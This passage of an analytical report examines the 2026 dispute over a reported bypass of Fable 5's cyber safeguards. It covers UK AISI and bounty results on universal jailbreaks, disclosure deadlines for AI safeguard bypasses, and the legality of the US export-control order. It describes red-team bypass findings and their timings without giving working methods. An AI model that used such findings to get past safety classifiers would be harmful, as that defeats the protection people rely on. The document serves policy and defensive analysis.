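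Katie Moussouris objected in June that the behaviour in the report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would harm defenders, whereas officials insisted on a repair or a withdrawal. Lawrence reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Such a workaround would have defeated the purpose of releasing Fable 5 separately from Mythos 5, and blocking it would have been worth many false alarms. Anthropic says its tests found no such workaround.

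The patch partly supports the officials' position. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that, by the company's own figures, almost always stops the reported technique. "Cannot be fixed" was therefore too strong if it meant that nobody could block the behaviour.

Moussouris had predicted the patch's drawbacks more accurately. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote after the patch that defensive work now triggered the filter and went to a weaker model, and that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. She argued that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, so the filtered model is the best they can get. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign models or models whose weights anyone can download. She also warned that every US developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters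 to avoid facing export controls too. Days later, OpenAI announced a tenfold increase in blocking, which is consistent with her warning, although OpenAI says the reason is that attackers adapt to its defences.

She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs. Her complaint would be easier to assess if she or Anthropic had published a count of blocked defensive requests.

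When the new classifier blocks a request like those in Amazon's report, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Opus 4.8 had matched Fable 5 on Amazon's material in Anthropic's tests, so the block makes little difference to a defender repairing a simple flaw or to an attacker. On harder code, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, the block hinders the defender more and may also stop an attacker from finding a new flaw. The patch is therefore worth having only if it prevents more harm on difficult code than it causes by leaving difficult flaws unrepaired, and nobody has published a measurement of either.

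Anthropic's own rules support Moussouris on simple or known flaws, because they class repairing them as benign use. Anthropic also wrote that it is beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix a flaw if many widely available models can find it. By the company's own tests, the flaws in the Amazon report were of that kind. The patch therefore blocks some work that Anthropic would prefer to allow, which the company accepted to keep a wide margin.

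Anthropic soon changed its position. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed adjusted safety interventions among the changes in Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. That version was allowed to look for vulnerabilities, two months after Anthropic had tightened the filter on a technique that did roughly that. Exploit development stayed blocked, so the officials' insistence on a repair now looks better justified for Amazon's one exploit demonstration than for the rest of Amazon's report.

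### How close safeguards come to being complete

Blocking one reported technique is a much smaller task than building the unbreakable guardrails that officials reportedly wanted, and the patch can't show whether such guardrails are possible. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying they probably aren't, but measurements by UK AISI support that view.

UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its universal bypasses drew out forbidden information almost as accurately as if the model had no safeguards. In tests of two leading systems on biological misuse, bypassing the first took ten minutes and relied on a publicly known weakness, while the second took seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new technique.

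Times from different tests are only roughly comparable, because the testers had different skills, different inside information and different standards for success.

| System | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, biology | UK AISI | Universal bypass in 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, biology | UK AISI | Universal bypass in over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | UK AISI, reported in 2026 | Universal bypass in 6 hours |
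| Anthropic's older classifier design, weapons | Bounty hunters | Four universal bypasses, 27 hours each on average |
| Redesigned classifier, weapons | Bounty hunters | One universal bypass, 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version, weapons | Bounty hunters, then other experts | None by the bounty hunters, some by the experts |
| Final version, weapons | Bounty hunters | None in about 1,700 hours |

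The last four rows come from Anthropic, which used testers' own estimates of the time to each bypass. The rows show steady progress, but the numbers are small. At the older design's failure rate, testers should have found about four high-risk techniques in their attempts against the final version, but they found one. That is encouraging, though luck could explain part of the difference.

The two-stage version shows why claims that nobody has found a universal bypass need caution. It survived its bounty test, but experts outside the programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic had also reported in early 2025 that its first classifiers had held up against universal bypasses through an estimated 4,720 hours of human attacks. Further testing of that design later found the four universal bypasses in the table. The number of hours without a success depends on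 who is attacking as well as on the safeguard. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, the outside firms that tested Fable 5 after its bounty programme found no universal bypass either, yet UK AISI built a bypass for single exchanges within hours.

Patches have a mixed record against variants. The GPT-5.5 bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With GPT-5.6, the institute could test the repaired versions, and it kept finding bypasses despite the tenfold increase in blocking. After government testing in 2025, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address a whole class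 of weaknesses. This should protect better against variants than blocking a single technique, though the later bypasses show that it did not protect against everything.

A successful bypass can still leave the attacker with a less capable model. When Anthropic applied two techniques that had got past its older classifiers to Claude Opus 4, the model's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. But the drop differed a lot between the two, and UK AISI's best bypasses reduce capability very little, so a developer can't rely on this effect.

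Differences in how well systems resist attack seem to depend more on the developer's effort than on the model's intelligence. UK AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and it concluded that safeguards are strong where companies have worked on them. This somewhat supports the officials' view that developers are responsible for the gaps. A company that puts in more effort can make a bypass much harder, even if it can't rule one out. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

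The same spending may provide less protection in cybersecurity than in biology. Davies said that defeating safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Part of the gap exists because companies have put more effort into the biological safeguards. UK AISI also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block nearly all of it without refusing many harmless requests. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, and making a filter harder to bypass blocks more of them.

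## Deadlines for disclosure and repair

Anthropic announced Fable 5's new classifier on 30 June, at least 18 days after Amazon told it about the bypass. Whether that was fast or slow is hard to judge, because AI developers, testers and governments had never agreed how long such a repair should take. Software security has had time limits for many years. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a repair or an agreed deadline. Several organisations publish their deadlines.

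### The deadlines in software security

Two international standards, which Katie Moussouris co-wrote, describe the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor deals with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory for users about the flaw and its repair. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work, which ISO divides into preparation, receipt, verification, developing a remedy, release and follow-up.

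ISO/IEC 29147 lets the people involved decide how many days to allow. According to ISO's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of that standard, no single fixed process suits every disclosure. A vendor's published policy must include a way to contact the vendor, but a disclosure timeline is optional. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018) is still the current edition, though ISO plans to revise it. A working group has also drafted a replacement for the other standard, ISO's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, which is meant for anyone who handles vulnerabilities, not only vendors.

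Finders and coordinators therefore set the deadlines themselves. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a neutral coordinator, publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and argues that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help.

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to release a patch, then gives users 30 days to install it before the details are published. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, for example, the details become public on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details that day, unless the vendor has committed to releasing a patch within 14 more days. The security firm VulnCheck allows 120 days and gives no extensions, according to its *Vulnerability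 Disclosure Policy*.

All three move faster when attackers are already using a flaw.

| Organisation | Ordinary deadline | Deadline if attackers are using the flaw | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter, decided case by case | For hard changes, such as changes to a technical standard |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for installation | 7 days, plus 30 for installation | 14 days, or 3 if attackers are using the flaw |
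| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

Anthropic's repair would have met the ordinary deadlines but not a seven-day one. The US government gave the company only hours. A software vendor that misses one of the ordinary deadlines faces publication of the flaw, whereas Anthropic faced the loss of its product.

### What a deadline does for finders, vendors and users

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Such delays are more harmful because attackers regularly discover the same flaws that researchers report.

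A deadline lets the finder press for a repair without threatening anyone, because the date is the same for every vendor. CERT/CC argues that without a responsible route to publication, researchers often feel they have to go public on their own to force a vendor to act. A fixed date also helps the vendor's security team get engineers assigned to the work. Users get either a patch or a warning, which lets them switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks.

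Project Zero's figures suggest that deadlines work. Of the 1,927 flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. One vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and it acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those from researchers who set no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying other repairs.

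Project Zero is known for strict deadlines, but it has also made exceptions in ten of about 2,100 cases, sometimes to wait for a difficult repair. The longest took 216 days and was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. Four of the ten involved flaws that attackers were already using, so they had seven-day deadlines, but they took between 23 and 101 days.

If a vendor refuses to repair a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details without waiting for the deadline, along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It reasons that a vendor that doesn't regard the behaviour as a security problem has no grounds for keeping it secret. Project Zero says this has noticeably improved how vendors assess its reports. AI developers have an interest in calling a bypass trivial. The same rule could make them think harder before rating a finding at zero, because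 they would then have to accept its publication.

In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero also announces publicly that it has filed a report, within about a week of filing it. The team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running in late 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

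A similar public entry for the Amazon report would have shown when Anthropic first heard of the bypass, which was still unknown days after the shutdown. But Willis designed the trial mainly for software that passes through several companies before it reaches users, and he concedes that it may bring unwelcome attention to a vendor when only that vendor can make the repair. The developer of a hosted model is usually in that position. He also relies on a consensus that software flaws are neither surprising nor alarming, and the events of June suggest that no such consensus exists yet for AI safeguards.

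### How far the analogy goes

A safeguard bypass fits ISO's definition of a vulnerability well, since the definition covers behaviour of a product or service that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. A remedy may remove the vulnerability or reduce its effects. AI developers can therefore use much of the existing process for receiving, confirming and tracking reports, but the deadlines are harder to apply to AI models.

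Most software flaws have an identifiable cause, such as a missing check in the code, and engineers can show that a repair removes it. A safeguard bypass usually has no such cause. OpenAI told researchers on its bug-bounty page that model safety problems do not fit well in a bounty programme because they are not individual bugs. Anthropic similarly says in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

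The finder and the developer need to agree on what counts as a repair before they set a deadline. If blocking the reported prompts is enough, the developer can meet almost any deadline with a narrow patch. A better test would measure how often the safeguard blocks the technique and a set of variants chosen by someone other than the developer. Publishing the details after a narrow patch could give attackers a starting point for finding the variants that still work.

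Project Zero waits an extra 30 days before publishing details of a patched flaw, to give users time to install the patch. The developer of a hosted model can change a classifier for everyone at once, so that time would be better spent testing variants of the bypass and counting the legitimate requests that the changed classifier blocks.

Attackers also learn less from a patch to a hosted classifier than from a software patch. They routinely take software patches apart to find out what was wrong, which is why VulnCheck treats any published patch as a public disclosure. They can't take apart a classifier that runs only on the developer's machines. They could still send it many requests to see what it has started blocking, but this is slower and leaves traces in the developer's logs. This weakens the case for publishing the technique soon after the repair.

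Project Zero's main defence of publishing unrepaired flaws also works badly for bypasses. The team argues that each of its reports usually gives an attacker only one part of a working attack. Anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report, and less skilled attackers prefer flaws that take little further work. A bypass can be that kind of flaw, because the method may be text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Describing a bypass that needs long preparation and many attempts gives away less, but if the bypass is simple and powerful, Project Zero's reasoning counts against publishing the prompts.

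Publicly disclosing a safeguard bypass also does much less to help potential victims protect themselves than disclosing a flaw in a web browser. People who use a flawed browser can install the update or change browsers. A bypass of a cyber safeguard endangers hospitals and companies that may never have used the model, and learning that someone has bypassed Fable 5 gives them nothing in particular to repair. Disclosure can still put pressure on the developer.

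When a technique works on several companies' models, the first repair shouldn't start the countdown to publication while the other models are still vulnerable. Software security groups differ on how widely to share a report before publication. CERT/CC gives early information to anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. Project Zero by default declines to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. For bypasses, CERT/CC's approach seems better, since each developer has to train and test its own safeguard and would otherwise start only when the technique became public.

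In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The same month, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a centre to pass reports to every developer affected. The centre would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It could also decide when the last important repair was ready, which no single developer can know.

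### What developers promise

Anthropic's most specific promises, made on 30 June, are to monitor its key reporting channels around the clock and to begin preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms their severity. It doesn't say how quickly it will confirm severity or how soon after that the measures will be in place.

Neither the June post nor the July post on the draft severity scale gives a deadline for less severe bypasses. Under the draft scale, Anthropic can rate a bypass as more severe if it has no quick repair, so some of the highest-rated bypasses will take the longest to repair. A workable timetable therefore needs separate deadlines for temporary measures and the lasting repair.

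Besides the HackerOne programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5, Anthropic runs one for universal bypasses of its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted researchers can submit reports at any time.

OpenAI's stated response time for software flaws does not cover safeguard bypasses. Under its policy on assigning public identification numbers to flaws, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, but it sends people who have found jailbreaks to other channels. The public bounty for safety problems that OpenAI (2026) launched in March also excludes jailbreaks, though the company may pay for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear repair. OpenAI handles some bypasses in private campaigns, including a continuing programme for universal bypasses of its biology safeguards. OpenAI (2026) doubled that programme's reward to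 $50,000 in July. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Such an agreement may well be sensible when the subject is biological weapons. But it takes away the finder's main means of pressure, because a deadline isn't credible if the finder can't publish. Tenable could set a deadline for the flaw it found in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replied before that date.

OpenAI also allows itself more freedom to disclose flaws publicly than it allows people who report flaws to it. It asks them to keep quiet while it works on a repair, and sets no deadline for that work. When it finds flaws in other companies' software, it doesn't commit to a strict timetable either, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish if attackers are using the flaw or if the vendor hasn't acted with enough diligence. Letting outside testers publish in the same two cases would be a modest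 reform, provided they left out any working method of bypassing the safeguard.

Google took a similar position to OpenAI's when it opened a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. The bounty excluded jailbreaks, and Google asked users to report problem content through the product. All three companies accept some reports about unsafe model behaviour, but none has publicly promised to repair an ordinary bypass within a fixed time.

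There are reasonable arguments for this caution, but they justify a long deadline for minor findings, not leaving the tester without any date. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to detect and stop attacks that get past its other safeguards. If a company can close an attacker's account within an hour, retraining the classifier is less urgent. A strict deadline for every minor bypass could also push developers towards crude filters that block many harmless requests.

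### When the law requires a report

Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States set deadlines for reporting serious problems to the authorities, but not for repairing them.

| Rules | What starts the clock | First report due | Does a bypass that caused no harm start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |
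| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, with a fuller report by 72 hours | No |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, under the amended definition |

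The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harm such as a death or serious damage to property. Companies that sign the code also agree to update their safety report on a model if something materially undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. A bypass that gave the public the abilities of Mythos 5 might well do that before anyone was hurt, but the code only requires the update within a reasonable time.

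The Cyber Resilience Act is the hardest of the four to apply. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, three months after the Fable 5 dispute. They cover software and hardware products and the remote processing those products depend on, but mostly not services that people use through a website. The Act may therefore cover an installed coding assistant but not the same model used in a web browser. The duty to report a flaw applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A trusted tester isn't a malicious actor, but it is less clear whether a criminal who bypasses a safeguard from their own paid account has exploited the system in the sense the Act intends.

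SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines most critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident can also count without any harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This exception does not cover a user getting past a filter.

New York came closer to covering bypasses. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A universal bypass might have met that test even if it had harmed no one. The amended law follows California's definition much more closely.

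On the public facts, none of these rules would have required Anthropic to report Amazon's finding. That is sensible for minor bypasses, because regulators would otherwise receive many reports about prompts that only produce what a weaker model can already produce. It is harder to defend for the most serious bypasses, because a developer could confirm a universal bypass of its cyber safeguards and have no duty to report it until someone used it to do damage. Anthropic's voluntary promise to notify US officials doesn't solve this, because the company decides which bypasses qualify. The law could instead require a report once a bypass is confirmed as severe on a published scale, whether or not it has caused harm.

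### A model timetable

The timetable below combines these policies, and no organisation has adopted it. A low-severity finding is a narrow bypass that adds only a little to what other tools can do. A critical finding is a bypass that unlocks help with dangerous work that other tools can't match, or one that attackers are already using to do serious damage. Deadlines are in days from the tester's report.

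| Step | Low finding | Critical finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | 3 business days | Within hours, day or night | OpenAI's target for software flaws; Anthropic's round-the-clock team |
| Reproduce and rate it | Day 14 | Day 1 | The verification phase in ISO's process, with time limits added here |
| Tell officials and other affected developers | Other developers only, once rated | Within 24 hours of confirmation | The Cyber Resilience Act's first deadline; CERT/CC's early sharing |
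| Take temporary measures | Usually none | Begin on confirmation, finish by day 7 | Anthropic's promise; Google Project Zero's deadline for flaws in use |
| Finish a repair tested on variants | Day 90 | Day 45 | Google Project Zero; CERT/CC |
| Announce that a report exists | Day 7 | When temporary measures are in place | Willis, with a delay added for critical findings |
| Publish a summary without the method | 30 days after the repair, or on day 90 if there is none | 30 days after the repair, or on day 45 if there is none | Google Project Zero |
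| Publish the method | With the summary, if the rating would stay low | Not while it works on any major model | Google Project Zero's reasoning about attacks that need little further work |

The summary should name the safeguard that failed and the models used for comparison, and give the severity rating and the results of tests on variants. UK AISI already publishes findings about bypasses without releasing the prompts, so this much openness is practical. Other developers and government institutes would get the full method privately, because they need it to test their own safeguards and check the repair.

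A finding can be rated low partly because few people know the technique. If its rating would rise to medium or high once the technique became widely known, it should stay private for longer.

Forty-five days is a guess at how quickly a developer can fix a critical finding. Anthropic trained and tested its June classifier in less than half that time, but it was dealing with one narrow technique, its most capable model was offline, and it had strong reasons to hurry. A universal bypass might require redesigning the safeguards. In that case, it would be reasonable to follow CERT/CC's practice of allowing more time for fundamental changes, as long as the temporary measures were working.

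Anthropic and the officials would have put Amazon's finding in different columns. Anthropic considered it low severity at most, which would mean the repair came more than two months before the deadline. The officials considered it critical, so they could fairly have demanded temporary measures within a week, such as sending a much wider range of security questions to the fallback model. Under either column, a finished repair would not have been due on the day the government first asked for one.

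The timetable is weakest when a developer misses the seven-day limit. In software, the finder can respond by publishing the flaw, and that prospect usually prompts the vendor to act. Publishing a critical bypass of a model's safeguards would mostly hurt the people attackers then targeted. An outside institute could instead announce that the bypass still works, which would put some pressure on the developer without revealing the method, though it might also encourage attackers to look for the gap. If that failed too, the remaining options would be to restrict access to the model or withdraw it.

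## What a government can ask for and what it can order

A government that wants a model restricted or withdrawn can ask the developer to act, threaten it or issue an order. It can also make a rule in advance that covers every developer. In June 2026 US officials used the first three methods on two companies. There was no federal rule on when a developer had to take a model down.

| Kind of pressure | Example | What the developer may do |
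|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first | Agree, bargain or refuse, with no legal penalty for refusing |
| Request backed by a threat | Officials told Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it | Refuse, and risk the threatened action |
| Formal order | The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June | Comply, apply for a licence or sue; ignoring it risks prosecution |
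| Rule for every developer | The EU's AI Act | Comment on the draft, prepare, comply, and challenge decisions in court |

OpenAI agreed to the request. It released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The public release followed on 9 July, so the request delayed it by about two weeks. OpenAI could legally have refused, but Fable 5 was still offline under a government order on the day of the limited release, which would make any developer hesitate.

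A threat is harder to assess, because its legality depends on whether the government has the power it threatens to use and why it would use that power. Courts have disagreed about this in Anthropic's older dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused certain military uses of its models. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Northern California called the label "unlawful retaliation". In a parallel case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges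 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Those cases concern government purchasing, not export restrictions. But they suggest that a developer that defies a government threat can't count on quick or consistent protection from the courts.

### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the department's export controls, has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The government doesn't publish them, and wider public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials like them because they take effect immediately, whereas a new regulation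 would normally go through public notice and comment.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, adds that the requirement applied until further notice and the letter explained how to apply for a licence. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the export rules, so under the letter's terms a green-card holder could have kept using Fable 5, but a colleague on a work visa could not.

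Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an export-control expert as saying that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users, or serving military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

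Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described it differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right if the letter named the risk the regulation covers but gave no evidence of it.

The missing details made the order hard to satisfy. To repair a safeguard, a developer needs to know what failed and what result will be good enough. The four House members who questioned the order on 18 June asked what criteria the department would use to lift the licence requirement and for the name of the person who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

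### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

To keep serving Americans and permanent residents, Anthropic would have had to separate them from everyone else. A website can estimate a user's country from their internet address, but not their nationality, and the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check.

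Business customers make the problem harder because one company's account may serve staff of several nationalities. For example, Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, used Fable 5 to build its product. Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. A total shutdown drew more attention than a partial one would have. But the practical difficulty seems to have been real. When the department later let selected organisations use Mythos 5, it exempted their foreign employees too. Otherwise those organisations would have had to sort their staff by nationality.

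Law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that controlling the model's weights could stop some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. His essay in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is also one of the more sympathetic accounts of the government's legal position.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information sent to another country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The order's legality therefore depends largely on whether answering a prompt releases the technology behind the model.

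Past government practice suggests that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a legal note on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support this view. The opinions were still on the bureau's website, and companies have relied on them for years.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, design or source code. The essay concludes that calling an exchange of prompts and answers a release is "a considerable stretch".

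Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the export rules. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions. Legislators sometimes write a power into law just to remove doubt, and a bill passed by only one chamber can't settle the meaning of a 2018 statute.

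Even if remote use can be an export, the model has to be something the department controls. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify that other item. It also says this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule from January 2025 covered the weights of some models, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it.

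The order's worldwide reach is a separate problem. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign persons from every country, whatever they used the models for. A Canadian writing legal software needed a licence on the same terms as a Chinese military officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on this ground is unprecedented.

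The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe section 4817 requires before the government controls an emerging technology. The department answered, in Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony, that the order needed no interagency review.

### The government's best answer

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, called the legal authority "plausible" but said the facts were murky. His best argument for the government is based on the model's answers. If Fable 5 writes exploit code for someone abroad, the code may itself count as technology, because it is information that a person could need to use cyberattack tools covered by the export rules. The user clearly receives the code, so it is much easier to show that it was released.

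The government could then defend a complete ban on foreign access as a precaution. If the safeguards can't reliably block dangerous answers, the department can't know in advance which conversations will produce one. On this theory, the legal case, like the technical one, depends on how much a bypass could get out of Fable 5, which is disputed. If Anthropic is right that the technique revealed nothing beyond the abilities of weaker models, a ban on every foreign user is hard to justify even as a precaution.

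The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter restricted the two models without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone use. Answers a model hasn't yet written also provide only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

The department could also argue that access to a model resembles a slow transfer of the technology if foreign laboratories can extract the model's abilities by sending it enough questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of copying a model through its answers shouldn't count for more than the possibility of reconstructing source code.

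Officials could defend the worldwide reach by pointing out that a foreign intelligence service can open an account in a friendly country. That is a good reason to include users outside China and Russia, though it doesn't obviously justify including every foreign customer and employee.

The argument about outputs is the strongest of these, but it better supports a narrower order. The department could have ordered Anthropic only to prevent foreign users from getting exploit code. The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules as they apply to the letter it actually sent.

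Other legal tools also had problems. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes export control as the wrong instrument, but probably the only one immediately available. If so, Anthropic's foreign users lost access mainly because export control was the tool officials had available.

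### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington, saying that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in its complaint, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the model and its answers were informational materials. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he feared that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

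Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the department lifted the controls. The court therefore never decided whether remote use of a model is an export. A developer that receives a similar letter can raise the same objections, but while a court considers them, it will have to obey the letter or risk prosecution.

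Anthropic responded to the suit by thanking the administration for working to resolve the situation. A developer in its position has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, because a lawsuit could take months and the department could restore the product with one letter. But if every company negotiates, the limits of the government's power may stay unclear for a long time.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

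The department first relaxed the order on 26 June, two weeks after issuing it, although Mayer Brown puts the gap at one week in its note. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Under the letter's main terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees.

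The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. On paper, Anthropic's foreign staff could now work with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to work with Fable 5, the public version that the company was trying to repair. Officials may have seen this as a formality because the two models share the same weights, but the order was still a poor fit for a concern about Fable 5's safeguards.

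In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The letter didn't say what that meant. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time. The remaining restrictions stayed in force until further notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

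The 30 June letter lifted the controls on both models, reportedly because of Anthropic's commitments and the department's new risk assessment. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. That aim is much broader than repairing one safeguard, and it gives other developers little idea of what they would have to do to get similar controls lifted.

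The four commitments that Anthropic published that day carry no penalty, but the department had shown that it can impose a licence requirement within hours. The threat of another letter is probably a stronger incentive for Anthropic than the commitments.

### What the June executive order says

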